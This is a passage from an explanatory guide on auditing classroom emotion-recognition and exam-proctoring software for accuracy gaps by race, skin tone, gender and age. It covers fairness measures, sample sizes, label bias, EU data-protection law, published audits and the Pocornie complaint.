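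The contract should also set a deadline for the vendor to report breaches to the school. Memorial University heard about the ProctorU theft on 19 August, 23 days after the files had appeared on the forum. Under the GDPR, a school normally has 72 hours from learning of a breach to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The vendor must tell the school "without undue delay", and a 24-hour limit in the contract would give both sides a specific deadline to check.

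## Measuring accuracy differences between groups

Overall accuracy can be high even when a system makes frequent errors about a small group, as in the earlier example of one autistic student in a class of 30. Auditors therefore test each group separately and report the accuracy gap, which is the difference between two groups in the share of outputs that match the reference labels.

### Choosing the output and the groups

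The audit should test the output that someone acts on. In the invented case of fourteen-year-old Mai, the product calculates emotion probabilities and an engagement score, but her teacher responds only to the amber alert. Two groups can have nearly the same average score but very different numbers of alerts if one group's scores cluster just below the threshold of 50. The auditor should therefore run the product with the school's own settings and count the alerts for each group.

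Which errors matter most depends on what the school does with an alert. If the teacher offers help, the students whom the system misses lose out, but if the teacher lowers a participation mark, false alerts do the harm. Before seeing the results, the school should decide how large an accuracy gap between groups it would accept, because it may be more willing to excuse a large gap once it has paid for the equipment.

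The audit should cover at least skin tone, gender and age, as well as combinations of them. *TrustSkin* (Cabanas, Pedro and Mery, 2025) cites the best-known example, a 2018 test of commercial programs that guessed people's gender from their faces. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women, compared with 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Separate averages for women and for darker-skinned people would have made the problem look smaller.

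Testing combinations of characteristics quickly increases the number of students needed. Three bands of skin tone, two genders and two age bands make twelve groups, and 400 students in each would mean 4,800 students. A vendor, a regulator or a group of schools can organise a test of that size. A single school usually cannot, but it can still test the largest groups and ask the vendor for results on the others.

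### Collecting footage and labels

The footage should come from the rooms where the product will run, with the same cameras, distances and lighting. It should include moments chosen at random as well as clear ones, since the judges in McDaniel and colleagues' study agreed far more often at moments they had picked themselves. If most of the darker-skinned students sit far from the window, the auditor cannot tell whether their skin tone or their seats caused the errors. Filming each student in several seats lets the auditor separate the two effects.

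A face the software fails to detect should count as an error. Suppose an audit uses 400 clips per group, the detector misses 8 faces in group A and 40 in group B, and the software labels 75% of the remaining clips correctly in both groups. A vendor that excludes the missed faces can report no accuracy gap. Counting them as errors gives an accuracy of 73.5% for group A and 67.5% for group B. Auditors should also record whether the product treats a missed face as no data, which can leave a student without help, or as inattention, which can cause a false alert.

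The best starting point for reference labels is students' own reports, supplemented by labels from observers who have not seen the software's output. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), a study of written posts, offers a useful way to choose the observers. Each post had labels from its writer, from three people who shared the writer's age group, gender and racial group, and from three people who differed from the writer on at least two of these traits. An audit that did the same with video could check whether observers misread some students more than others.

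The results should report accuracy for each emotion as well as overall. A system could be better at recognising happiness in one group and anger in the other. These gaps would partly cancel out in the overall figure, but accuracy on happiness does not make up for wrongly labelling a student as angry.

### Recording skin tone

Auditors can record skin tone with a scale or calculate it from a picture. The Fitzpatrick scale has six types and describes how skin reacts to ultraviolet light. According to *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), researchers developed it mainly with white populations, and it represents darker tones poorly. The Monk scale, designed by the sociologist Ellis Monk, has ten tones based on how skin looks and is a better choice for testing a camera.

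People often disagree about which Monk tone they see. *Skin Tone in the Wild* (Matias, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) compared three annotators' labels for 1,000 people. Pairs of annotators chose the same tone only 38.8% of the time but were within one tone of each other 88% of the time. An audit should therefore combine neighbouring tones into three or four bands, then check whether moving the borders by one tone changes the result.

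Computed measures avoid disagreement between people but depend on the picture. Most use a colour system called CIELAB, in which L\* is lightness from 0 to 100, a\* runs from green to red and b\* from blue to yellow. The most common measure is the individual typology angle (ITA), in degrees:

ITA = arctan((L\* − 50) / b\*) × 180/π

A higher individual typology angle (ITA) means lighter skin. Suppose Mai sits by the window and her skin has an L\* of 65 and a b\* of 15 in the picture. Her ITA is 45 degrees, which Cabanas and colleagues class as medium. If she moves to a darker seat and her L\* falls to 58, her ITA is 28 degrees, which is below their limit of 30 for dark skin, so she is now classed as dark even though her skin has not changed.

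*Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables* (2025) describes how researchers derive Fitzpatrick groups by dividing the individual typology angle (ITA) into six bands. A vendor that reports results by Fitzpatrick type may therefore have calculated the types from pixels, so a buyer should ask how they were assigned.

Lighting can cause much larger errors than in Mai's case. Matias and colleagues warn that someone with the darkest Monk tone, 10, may look like a 3 in intense light. *A Lightweight Differentiable Method for Real-Time Skin Rendering and Digitization* (2026) found that tones computed from evenly lit pictures still often differed from the tones that 45 participants chose for themselves. It attributes this partly to human perception, but adds that the Monk scale's own reference colours come from uncalibrated lighting.

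The most practical solution is to record one skin tone per student rather than one per clip, as Matias and colleagues did for the people in their dataset. The student and a trained rater can each choose a tone in even light, with the printed scale beside the student's face. The auditor can then record the brightness of each clip and check whether dim light causes more errors for some tones than for others.

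An audit that needs both race and skin tone should record them separately, because neither reliably indicates the other. Students of the same race can have very different skin tones, and students of Tamil and Nigerian descent can have the same one. The two measures also help to explain different errors. Skin tone is more useful for investigating faces that the software fails to detect, because a camera responds to the light that skin reflects. Race is more useful for investigating errors in emotion labels, because the people who assign them may be influenced by the race they think they see. Discrimination law also generally protects race rather than a position on a skin-tone scale. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* cites a review which found that many computer vision studies confuse race with skin tone.

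### How the choice of measure changes the result

Cabanas and colleagues tested how much the measure of skin tone matters. They trained a small neural network on AffectNet, a large collection of faces from the web, to recognise eight emotions, and tested it on 2,864 pictures. They sorted these pictures into light, medium and dark groups twice, once by ITA and once by lightness and hue. Hue, calculated as arctan(b\*/a\*), takes account of redness, which ITA ignores. Lightness determined most of the groups, and hue helped to move certain brown tones into the dark group.

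The results differed even though the model and its answers were the same both times. In the table, recall is the share of pictures with a given emotion that the model labelled correctly, and F1 combines recall with precision.

| Result | Sorted by ITA | Sorted by lightness and hue |
|---|---|---|
| Largest F1 gap between groups | 0.050 | 0.080 |
| Largest recall gap between groups | 0.091 | 0.106 |
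| Recall for anger, dark group | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| Recall for surprise, dark group | 0.56 | 0.20 |

Cabanas and colleagues argue that ITA mixes people with medium and dark skin, so studies that rely on it may underestimate disparities. This is plausible because putting people in the wrong groups tends to make the groups look alike. But the researchers had no direct skin measurements to show which method was right. The dark group under the lightness and hue method also contained only 52 pictures, fewer than seven per emotion on average, so one picture could change the recall for an emotion by about 15 percentage points.

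Averaging the published recall figures for the eight emotions, with skin grouped by lightness and hue, gives 0.50 for the dark group, 0.41 for the light group and 0.39 for the medium group. The gap of 0.106 therefore favours the dark group and does not show that the model worked worst for people with dark skin. The F1 gaps are harder to interpret, because averaging the published scores gives gaps of about 0.08 for ITA and 0.03 for lightness and hue, the reverse of the reported order. The study is good evidence that the choice of measure can change an audit's result, but weak evidence about which group the model works worse for. An audit report should name the group with the worse result and give the number of pictures used to calculate each percentage.

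### When the labels are biased

Biased reference labels can hide an accuracy gap between groups or create a false one. Chen and Joo (2021), in *Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition*, looked for such bias by comparing the labels given to men and women who made the same facial movements. In RAF-DB, a collection of faces from the web, they selected pictures in which software had detected both raised cheeks and raised lip corners. Labellers had called 90.5% of the women happy, but 80.8% of the men. In collections of web images, men were also more likely than women to be labelled angry when they made the same facial movements. Chen and Joo found no significant differences of this kind in two collections of laboratory photographs.

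Suppose 100 women and 100 men are all happy and smiling, and observers label 90 of the women and 81 of the men as happy. If an audit treats those labels as correct, software that copies the observers exactly will seem 100% accurate for both groups and pass, although it misses 10 happy women and 19 happy men. Software that correctly calls everyone happy will seem 90% accurate for women and 81% for men, so the audit will report a 9-point gap even though the software made no errors.

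Models learn this bias from their training data. Chen and Joo trained a model on another web collection and tested it on laboratory pictures in which 36.3% of each gender were happy. It labelled 39.2% of the women and 33.4% of the men as happy. When they changed some training labels so that women and men making the same facial movements were labelled "happy" at the same rate, the figures became 36.6% for women and 36.0% for men.

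The evidence on race is less clear. Chen and Joo found no systematic racial bias in the "happy" labels, but most of the people in their pictures were White. The review *Priors and prejudice* cites many studies in which people wrongly saw anger more often in Black faces than in White ones, especially if they scored high on implicit prejudice. In the experiment *Masking our emotions*, however, participants wrongly saw anger more often in White actors. The actors were adults with textbook expressions, so the result may not apply to children in a classroom, but it is a good reason not to assume the direction of the bias.

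An auditor can measure label bias with Chen and Joo's method. Trained coders record the facial muscle movements in a sample of clips, and the auditor checks whether clips with the same movements get the same emotion labels in every group. The auditor can also compare the labels with students' own reports of what they felt, because a prejudice shared by observers would not affect those reports in the same way.

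### Four measures of fairness

A system may meet one definition of fairness and fail another. In the formulas below, Y = 1 means the student is disengaged according to the reference label, and Ŷ = 1 means the software flags the student as disengaged. P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A) is the probability that the software flags a disengaged student in group A.

| Measure | In words | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gap | The difference in how often the software is right | P(Ŷ = Y \| A) − P(Ŷ = Y \| B) |
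| Equal opportunity | The software catches the same share of disengaged students in both groups | P(Ŷ = 1 \| Y = 1, A) = P(Ŷ = 1 \| Y = 1, B) |
| Equalised odds | Equal opportunity, and the same false positive rate in both groups | As above, and P(Ŷ = 1 \| Y = 0, A) = P(Ŷ = 1 \| Y = 0, B) |
| Demographic parity | The software flags the same share of each group | P(Ŷ = 1 \| A) = P(Ŷ = 1 \| B) |

The following example has 1,000 observations per group. In each group, 10% show real disengagement and the software catches 80% of them, but the false positive rate is 10% for group A and 20% for group B.

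| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Disengaged | 100 | 100 |
| Correct flags | 80 | 80 |
| Not disengaged | 900 | 900 |
| False flags | 90 | 180 |
| All flags | 170 | 260 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 47% | 31% |
| Overall accuracy | 89% | 80% |

The vendor could truthfully say that its product offers equal opportunity, because it flags 80% of disengaged students in both groups. But it fails equalised odds, because an attentive student in group B is twice as likely to be flagged as an attentive student in group A. It also fails demographic parity, because it flags 17% of group A and 26% of group B.

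Equal opportunity matters most if a flag only leads to help, although unnecessary help can embarrass students. If flags affect marks or discipline, false positive rates matter more, and the school should require equalised odds.

Demographic parity can be calculated without reference labels, so an auditor can use it when the labels are doubtful. But unequal flag rates do not prove that the software is biased. Suppose 10% of one group and 20% of another really are disengaged, and the software catches 80% of them with a false positive rate of 10% in both groups. It meets equalised odds but flags 17% of one group and 24% of the other. Software can also achieve demographic parity and still be useless, for example if it flags students at random.

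### How many clips and how many students

A gap in a small sample may be due to chance. Suppose the software is right about 72% of 400 independent clips in group A and 64% of 400 in group B. The gap is 8 points. Its standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary from sample to sample, is

√(0.72 × 0.28 / 400 + 0.64 × 0.36 / 400) = 0.033, or 3.3 points

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the gap, from about 1.6 to 14.4 points. The audit found a gap, but the data are compatible with either a trivial one or a very serious one.

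With 100 clips per group and the same percentages, the interval runs from about −5 to 21 points. It includes zero but also a gap of 20 points, so it would be misleading for a vendor to announce that the audit found "no significant difference". A school should ask for the interval and check whether it rules out the largest gap the school decided to accept.

Measuring equal opportunity requires even more data, because it uses only clips of students who really are disengaged. If these make up 10% of each group's 400 clips, the share that the software catches is estimated from 40 clips per group. For a catch rate of 80%, the 95% confidence interval is about 12 points either way in each group.

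These calculations assume that clips are independent, but clips of the same student are not. If the software mistakes Mai's resting face for anger once, it will probably do so again, so her twentieth clip adds much less information than the first clip of another student. Statisticians estimate this loss of information with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of clips per student and ρ is how strongly errors on the same student are correlated, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely).

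| Students per group | Clips per student | Total clips | Equivalent independent clips if ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 400 |
| 80 | 5 | 400 | 222 |
| 20 | 20 | 400 | 83 |

With 20 students per group, the 8-point gap would have an interval from about −6 to 22 points, even with 400 clips per group, so filming more students is better than filming the same ones for longer. If the auditor has several clips per student, the analysis should treat the student as the unit, for example by repeatedly drawing random samples of students, including all of each student's clips, and recalculating the gap each time.

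Treating several labels of the same item as independent can make a result look much stronger than it is. *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (2026) analysed 1,001 written descriptions of events, each with a known emotion and labels from five people. When all 5,005 labels were counted as independent, the error rate was 27.8% for men's texts and 23.6% for women's, with a p-value of 0.001. With one majority label per text, the error rates were 23.4% and 18.2%. This difference was slightly larger, but the p-value rose to 0.047, just below the usual cut-off of 0.05.

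Repeated pictures of the same person are also a problem if they are split between the training data and the test. Matias and colleagues warn that a neural network can then recognise the person or the background instead of learning the task, and suggest this explains why some skin tone programs report 99% accuracy. A vendor should confirm that none of the audited students contributed to its training data.

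### The privacy cost and the law on bias testing

To find out whether a system treats groups unequally, a school has to collect information it would not otherwise need, such as students' race or skin tone, and keep clips and scores it would otherwise delete within seconds. Reporting results for small groups can also identify individual students. If a report gives results for dark-skinned girls aged 14 in a class that has only one, everybody will know the results are hers.

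Race is sensitive data under the GDPR, and a skin tone record can be too if it reveals racial or ethnic origin. The GDPR does not list gender or age as sensitive, so a school needs only an ordinary legal ground to use them. The AI Act originally provided a special ground for using sensitive data only to providers of high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added Article 4a to the act, which since July 2026 has extended this ground to deployers, such as schools, and to providers of other AI systems. The regulation treats finding and correcting bias as a substantial public interest, which is one of the GDPR's special grounds.

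Deployers may use sensitive data in this way only if it is strictly necessary for finding and correcting bias that is likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause unlawful discrimination. They must also meet six conditions:

| Condition in Article 4a | What a school can do |
|---|---|
| Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective | Try existing test sets first |
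| Limits on reuse, and strong security that includes pseudonymisation | Store race and skin tone under codes, away from names |
| Strict, documented control of access | Name the few people who may open the file and log each use |
| No access by other parties | Keep the sensitive data away from the vendor |
| Deletion once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever is earlier | Set the deletion date before collecting anything |
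| A written explanation of why the data were strictly necessary | Add it to the record of data processing |

Article 4a's condition on other parties makes it harder to hire an outside auditor. The article does not explain whether an auditor working under the school's instructions counts as another party, so the school should ask its data protection authority. It is safer for the vendor to return the software's outputs under code numbers and for authorised school staff to match them with the demographic data. The auditor can then design the analysis and check the totals without seeing any student's race. Independent researchers and regulators are neither providers nor deployers, so they need a different legal ground.

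The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national data protection authorities, and the EDPS supported the extension in principle in *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026). They accepted that testing with sensitive data creates risks for the people in the test, but argued that undetected bias may harm many more people later. The European Commission had proposed a looser standard than strict necessity. The EDPB and EDPS asked lawmakers to restore strict necessity, and the final text does so. They also stressed that the GDPR continues to apply in full.

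Article 4a allows deployers to test for bias but does not require them to. It also does not make a banned system lawful, so a school in the EU cannot run emotion recognition in ordinary lessons just to test it for bias. The AI Act, as marked up by Osborne Clarke, separately bans systems that infer individuals' race from biometric data. This ban exempts the labelling of lawfully acquired datasets, but asking students to state their own race is more accurate and avoids the question of whether the exemption applies.

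A school can reduce the intrusion on students' privacy by testing in stages. Matias and colleagues' open dataset has 42,313 pictures of 3,564 people, labelled on the Monk Skin Tone scale. A vendor could use it to check whether its face detector misses faces with some skin tones more often, without filming any students. The pictures have no labels for engagement and were not taken in classrooms, so a good result would not be enough to approve the product, but a bad one could be enough to reject it before anyone records a child's race.

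## What audits have found by race and skin tone

Audits by race and skin tone have measured how accurately software labels expressions, how often it assigns negative emotions, and how often it fails to find a face. A false "angry" label may change how a teacher sees a student, while an undetected face can lock a student out of an exam. The audits of emotion labels used photographs, mostly of adults, and the best evidence from real students concerns face detection in remote exams. None of these audits compared emotion readings between racial groups in a real classroom, so schools cannot use them to predict error rates.

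### Anger and contempt in commercial software

*Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* (Rhue, 2018) tested two commercial services, Face++ and Microsoft's Face API, on photographs of professional basketball players. Both assigned more negative emotions to Black players than to White players. In The Conversation's *Emotion-reading tech fails the racial bias test*, Rhue reports that Face++ rated Black faces twice as angry as White faces on average, and that Microsoft's service rated them three times as contemptuous.

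The players may have had different expressions, so Rhue also compared players who smiled to the same degree. Face++ still rated the Black players angrier. It detected smiles on both Darren Collison, who is Black, and Gordon Hayward, who is White, but rated Collison nearly as angry as he was happy. Microsoft's service rated Black players as more contemptuous than White players, mainly when their expressions were ambiguous, and the gap disappeared as their smiles widened. Students' faces are often close to neutral, so this kind of error could be common in lessons even if a test on broad smiles found none.

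Rhue measured the software's tendency to assign negative emotions to players. The study could not measure accuracy because nobody had recorded what the players felt. The ratios are also hard to interpret without the underlying scores. If one group's contempt score is 1%, a score three times as high is still only 3%, which may never trigger an alert.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would withdraw emotion inference from the service, and Face++ may have changed since 2018. A vendor can fairly object to being judged by these results, but should then supply newer ones for its own product.

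### Negative labels on smiling and neutral faces

Newer research models make similar errors. In *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, Khan and Stinson (2025) tested two models that had ranked among the best on AffectNet and RAF-DB, which are collections of web images. The AffectNet model comes from a paper on recognising emotions and engagement in online learning, so it is closer to a school product than most research models.

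The researchers ran both models on FairFace, a collection of 108,000 faces that observers had sorted into seven racial groups. They sampled 2,650 results, aiming for 50 pictures for each combination of race and predicted emotion. Among the people the models had called angry, sad, disgusted or contemptuous, they counted how many were visibly smiling or had a neutral face. The last column is the sum of the two published percentages.

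| Race as seen by observers | Smiling | Neutral | Smiling or neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 23.4% | 32.7% | 56.1% |
| Latino | 29.8% | 42.7% | 72.5% |
| Southeast Asian | 37.7% | 41.6% | 79.3% |
| East Asian | 35.6% | 47.8% | 83.4% |
| Black | 33.0% | 51.2% | 84.2% |
| Indian | 35.2% | 53.9% | 89.1% |

The share of neutral faces was significantly higher for every other group than for White people, including Middle Eastern people (51.4%). The share of smiling faces was also significantly higher than for White people in every group except Latino and Middle Eastern people. The models did badly for every group. Even for White people, more than half of the negative labels contradicted the visible expression, and negative labels were much less reliable for Black people.

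Khan and Stinson conclude that the models were more likely to see negative emotions in smiling people who were not White. Their percentages don't quite show that, because they measure the share of negative labels that went to smiling people, not the share of smiling people who got negative labels. Suppose software wrongly gives a negative label to 10% of smiling faces in each of two groups, and correctly gives one to 150 scowling faces in each. If 500 people in group A are smiling, 50 of its 200 negative labels are wrong, or 25%. If 700 people in group B are smiling, 70 of its 220 are wrong, or 32%. The negative labels are less reliable for group B only because more people in that group are smiling.

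Part of the difference between groups may therefore come from differences in who was smiling in the FairFace photos. An auditor would need the false positive rate for each group to find out. The published percentages are a more useful kind of figure for a teacher who has just received an alert, because they show how often the label doesn't match the face. The exact values would differ in use, since Khan and Stinson sampled each emotion equally and real products report some emotions far more than others.

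### Seven models compared by race, gender and age

Hosseini, Pourramezan Fard and Mahoor (2025) conducted the broadest of the recent audits, *Faces of Fairness*. They combined AffectNet, RAF-DB, FER2013 and ExpW, another collection of web images, then trained seven models on 404,755 pictures and tested them on 22,858 others. They used DeepFace software to estimate each person's age, gender and race, with six racial groups.

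The researchers scored each model from 0 to 100 on each characteristic, with 0 meaning no difference between groups. Each score averaged four measures: equalised odds, equal opportunity, demographic parity and treatment equality, which compares groups' ratios of missed cases to false detections. For each measure, they used the result for the worst emotion.

| Model | Average accuracy | Age score | Gender score | Race score |
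|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 57.3% | 6.5 | 16.6 | 23.8 |
| ResNet | 54.7% | 9.2 | 12.7 | 22.1 |
| XceptionNet | 57.1% | 9.0 | 15.1 | 21.9 |
| ViT | 59.2% | 9.8 | 19.0 | 28.3 |
| CLIP | 47.5% | 11.6 | 18.4 | 20.2 |
| POSTER | 62.4% | 7.8 | 17.0 | 21.8 |
| CEPrompt | 61.7% | 7.6 | 14.6 | 23.9 |

All seven models score highest for race and lowest for age. The scores do not measure gaps in accuracy or show which racial group fared worst, so ViT's race score of 28.3 does not mean that it was 28 percentage points less accurate for Black people.

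How far the race scores exceed the gender scores depends heavily on treatment equality, for which ViT's race score reached 61.7. Without that measure, the average race scores range from 13.0 to 17.3 and the average gender scores from 11.7 to 13.8. The race average is still higher for every model, but only narrowly for some. On demographic parity alone, the gender score was higher than the race score for all seven models. The problem with race is clearest on equal opportunity, where race scores ranged from 19.2 to 27.3 and gender scores from 9.5 to 15.4. A large gap is also more likely to appear by chance among six racial groups than between two genders.

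The gender differences were largest for happiness, whether measured by equalised odds or demographic parity. The training pictures had a similar imbalance. About 53% of the women were labelled happy, compared with 35% of the men, while 4% of the women and 11% of the men were labelled angry.

The low age scores offer a school little reassurance, because DeepFace estimated that only 0.3% of the people in the four collections were 15 or younger. If the test pictures had the same mix, about 70 of the 22,858 showed someone of that age, or roughly ten for each emotion. The collections were also more skewed by age than by gender, even though the models had lower scores for age.

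More accurate models did not reliably have smaller gaps. ViT was the most accurate of the five models not designed specifically for facial expressions, but it had the highest race score. CLIP had the lowest race score in the table but the highest equal opportunity score, so a vendor could present it as either the best or the worst of the seven models by choosing the measure.

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021 to link pictures with text, is also the most similar of the seven to today's general-purpose AI models that interpret images. Its low accuracy is weak evidence of how those models perform, because Hosseini and colleagues trained only its final stage and newer models are far larger. If a product sends pictures to a general-purpose model, the school should ask for results by race for that exact model, and for a new test whenever the vendor changes the model.

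DeepFace's errors add another uncertainty. Hosseini and colleagues first argue that using the same software throughout keeps the comparisons valid, but later acknowledge that its errors may vary with race. The later point is more convincing because if DeepFace misclassifies many Indian faces, for example, the score partly compares the wrong people.

### Why errors can differ by race

Dark-skinned people are scarce in the training pictures. Khan and Stinson examined 761 pictures from AffectNet and RAF-DB and found that only 4% showed people with the darkest skin tones. In Hosseini and colleagues' four collections, DeepFace classified 59% of the people as White, 8% as Black and 2% as Indian. Training adjusts a network to reduce its total errors, and improving on a large group reduces them much more than improving on a small one.

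Exposure can cause errors even if the training pictures are balanced. A camera usually sets its exposure for the whole scene, so a bright window makes it darken everything else. Suppose a fold between the eyebrows reflects 20% less light than the skin around it, and the camera records brightness from 0 to 255. The fold will be 30 levels darker than a forehead recorded at 150, but only 8 levels darker than one recorded at 40. If random noise shifts each value by about 5, the software can easily find the fold on the brighter forehead but may miss it on the darker one. Better light on the face or a longer exposure would restore the contrast.

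Hosseini and colleagues attribute some of the bias in some models to the models' reliance on texture and lighting, which vary with skin tone. This is plausible, but they did not vary the lighting to test it.

Labellers' racial stereotypes may also pass into a model. Khan and Stinson cite a study by Halberstadt and colleagues on the tendency to see Black children as angry. In Hosseini and colleagues' data, however, labellers called similar shares of Black and White people angry (about 7% and 8%). Stereotypes could still affect how they labelled ambiguous faces, which these totals would not show. Khan and Stinson wanted to look for stereotyped labels but had too few pictures of dark-skinned people.

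Another problem is that many pictures described as natural are posed. Khan and Stinson judged 46.5% of their AffectNet sample and 35.3% of their RAF-DB sample to be posed. Their signs of posing were smiles without raised cheeks, recognisable actors in film or television scenes, plain studio backgrounds, and people looking straight at the camera in strong artificial light. These signs are reasonable but fallible, since someone can smile sincerely in front of a plain background. Khan and Stinson also sampled each emotion equally, although happy faces dominate both collections, so the percentages do not apply to the full collections.

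Posed pictures could widen racial gaps if actors perform racial stereotypes or if groups pose differently. Khan and Stinson raise both possibilities but did not test whether posing caused the errors in their audit. Hosseini and colleagues showed that accuracy varies with the source of the pictures. A model that was 57.0% accurate on the three collections used to train it was 45.9% accurate on AffectNet, which it had not seen. Accuracy also fell on ExpW but rose on RAF-DB and FER2013. Fairness results from web pictures may change just as unpredictably in a classroom.

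### Whether balanced training data close the gap

A vendor may respond to such findings by promising balanced training data. *Biased Heritage* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and colleagues, 2025) tested what kind of balance matters. A dataset has representational bias if it contains too few pictures of a group overall. It has stereotypical bias if a group's share varies between emotions, for example if White people appear in all the angry pictures and none of the sad ones.

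The researchers used software to estimate gender and race in AffectNet, then discarded pictures until every group had the same number for each emotion. From these balanced sets they drew smaller ones with a known amount of bias. Within the gender experiments and within the race experiments, every set had nearly the same size and mix of emotions, so neither could explain differences in the results. They trained three networks on each of 66 sets, for a total of 198.

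Stereotypical bias passed into the networks more strongly than representational bias. Its correlation with unfairness in their output was above 0.53 on all seven measures and reached 0.70 on demographic parity. Representational bias had almost no correlation with unfairness across all the experiments, but in the experiment that varied only this bias, its correlation with one measure reached 0.83. A shortage of pictures of a group therefore still matters. If a vendor says that 40% of its training pictures show people who are not White, the school should also ask for the percentage within each emotion.

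For a fixed number of pictures, removing stereotypical bias made the networks both fairer and more accurate. In the gender experiments, the most skewed training sets raised the error rate by up to 5%. These results are evidence against the argument that a fairer system must be less accurate.

Balancing AffectNet by race meant discarding most of its pictures. The full training set had 282,853 pictures, but the balanced version kept only 74,550 and left out Indian and Southeast Asian people because there were too few pictures of them. The sets used for training had about 14,900 pictures each, including 173 labelled "disgust", or about 35 for each racial group when balanced. The networks in the race experiments had error rates about 8% higher than those in the gender experiments, whose training sets were nearly eight times as large. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues attribute this difference to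 the smaller sets. They did not compare the balanced networks with one trained on all of AffectNet, so the 8% figure does not show exactly how much racial balancing raised the error rate.

Balanced training did not eliminate the measured differences by race either. Even without induced bias, the race scores were generally higher than the gender scores. Some of this may be chance, because the test set had only 3,488 pictures. If Black people made up the same share of the test set as of the training set, there were about 250 pictures of them, an average of about 36 per emotion. Comparing five racial groups rather than two genders also tends to raise the scores.

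Other attempts have had mixed success. Hosseini and colleagues cite work in which altering existing pictures to create more training examples helped little, and other work in which models remained biased despite corrective methods. They suggest recording how labellers' answers split, such as 60% "angry" and 40% "neutral", instead of forcing a single label, but they did not test whether this reduces racial gaps.

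None of these audits shows a retrained system that closed the race gap, so a vendor's statement that its software was "retrained on diverse data" does not establish that the gap has closed. The school should ask for error rates by race before and after retraining, measured on the same pictures, along with the change in overall accuracy. It should also check that the gap narrowed because results improved for the group with the highest error rate, since a vendor can also close a gap by making the software less accurate for everyone else.

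### Skin tone and flags in remote exams

Remote proctoring software usually has to detect a face before it can assess anything else, and it may treat a failure to detect one as suspicious. Yoder-Himes and colleagues examined this in *Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software* (2022), using real exams at the University of Louisville in autumn 2020. They collected Respondus Monitor's reports on 357 students in four large science and technology courses, with one exam per course. A researcher classified each student's skin tone from a photograph, and the team combined the classifications into three groups.

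| Average per exam | Darker skin (41 students) | Medium skin (187) | Lighter skin (129) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time with a face detected | 78% | 87% | 92% |
| All flags | 6.07 | 1.91 | 1.19 |
| "Missing from frame" flags | 4.79 | 1.39 | 0.83 |
| Share of exam time flagged | 7.64% | 3.33% | 1.56% |

The software gave students with darker skin about five times as many flags as those with lighter skin. It was also more likely to give them a medium or high priority for review, which moves their recordings up the instructor's list. It flagged students who identified as Black for an average of 2.80 minutes and those who identified as White for 0.85 minutes.

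To check whether behaviour explained the difference, the researchers watched the 298 recordings still available. They saw possible cheating in 12, none of which showed a Black student. The software had given 8 of these 12 students a low priority and 2 a high one. Noise, movement and covered faces did not differ significantly between groups. These checks make differences in behaviour an unlikely explanation and raise doubts about how well the priority score finds cheating.

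Lighting may be part of the cause. Students with darker or medium skin more often had light coming from behind or from the side. The researchers found no link between the position of the light and flags across all students, but the same light may obscure a dark face while hardly affecting a pale one. They also did not count how often each student left the frame, so the study cannot show how many "missing" flags were false.

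Women and men received similar numbers of flags overall, and the software detected men's faces slightly less often. The researchers conclude that women with the darkest skin faced the most bias, with 5.6 times as many flags as lighter-skinned women. That conclusion is based on 24 women and 17 men with darker skin. The software detected these women's faces for 78% of the exam and these men's for 81%, a small difference for groups of that size. The evidence of a gap by skin tone is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the gap is worse for women.

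The study covers one version of one product and does not measure emotion recognition. *Watching the watchers* (Burgess, Ginsberg and colleagues, 2022) provides some support for its results, as it also found that proctoring software flagged people with some skin tones more readily. A product that infers emotions from the same webcam would have to detect the same faces first.

Vendors sometimes advise students with darker skin to add a lamp. This may improve detection, but Yoder-Himes and colleagues warn that it singles those students out just before an exam and may add to their stress. If the software needs more light, the university should give every student the same instructions and check beforehand that they work for all skin tones. It should also not treat the software's failure to detect a face as evidence of cheating.

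### Robin Pocornie's complaint

Robin Pocornie, a Black master's student in bioinformatics at VU Amsterdam, took online exams with the proctoring software Proctorio during the pandemic. The software sometimes ejected her with messages such as "face not found" and "room too dark", according to Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software could be racist, says human rights institute* (2022). The university denied discrimination, and Proctorio told the university that an external investigation had found nothing wrong. Pocornie took the case to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which cannot issue binding rulings, impose fines or award damages.

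In December 2022, the Institute issued an interim ruling that she had shown enough to create a presumption of discrimination. It relied partly on research showing that such software generally works worse for people with darker skin. The university then had ten weeks to prove that the software had not discriminated, according to Privacy Web's *Eerste keer vermoeden van algoritmische discriminatie succesvol onderbouwd*. Some accounts still cite the interim ruling as if it had decided the case.

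Ad Valvas' *‘VU didn’t discriminate with software, but they did with handling the complaint’* reports that the university had shown that Pocornie's problems had other causes, including a poor internet connection and her glasses. In its final ruling on 17 October 2023, the Institute therefore found no discrimination through the software, but it did find discrimination in how the university handled her complaint, which had waited seven months. In VU Amsterdam's *Ruling Netherlands Institute for Human Rights* (2023), the university apologised and promised to review its complaint procedures.

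The ruling concerns one student's exams and does not establish that Proctorio works equally well for everyone. The Institute did not rule out that such software might discriminate in other situations, according to Times Higher Education's *University’s use of online proctor in exams ‘not discriminatory’* (2023). Proctorio acknowledges in its *Response to RTL Nieuws* that face detection depends on lighting. The ruling is compatible with the Louisville results, because software can fail more often for one group even if a particular failure had another cause.

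The case also shows how hard it is for a student to prove that an algorithm discriminated, as Bits of Freedom's *Monthly update on human rights & tech* (2023) emphasises. Pocornie could describe the error messages, but the university and the vendor had the records needed to explain them. An institution should log failed face detections, including the lighting and connection quality, and let the affected student see the log while a challenge is still possible.

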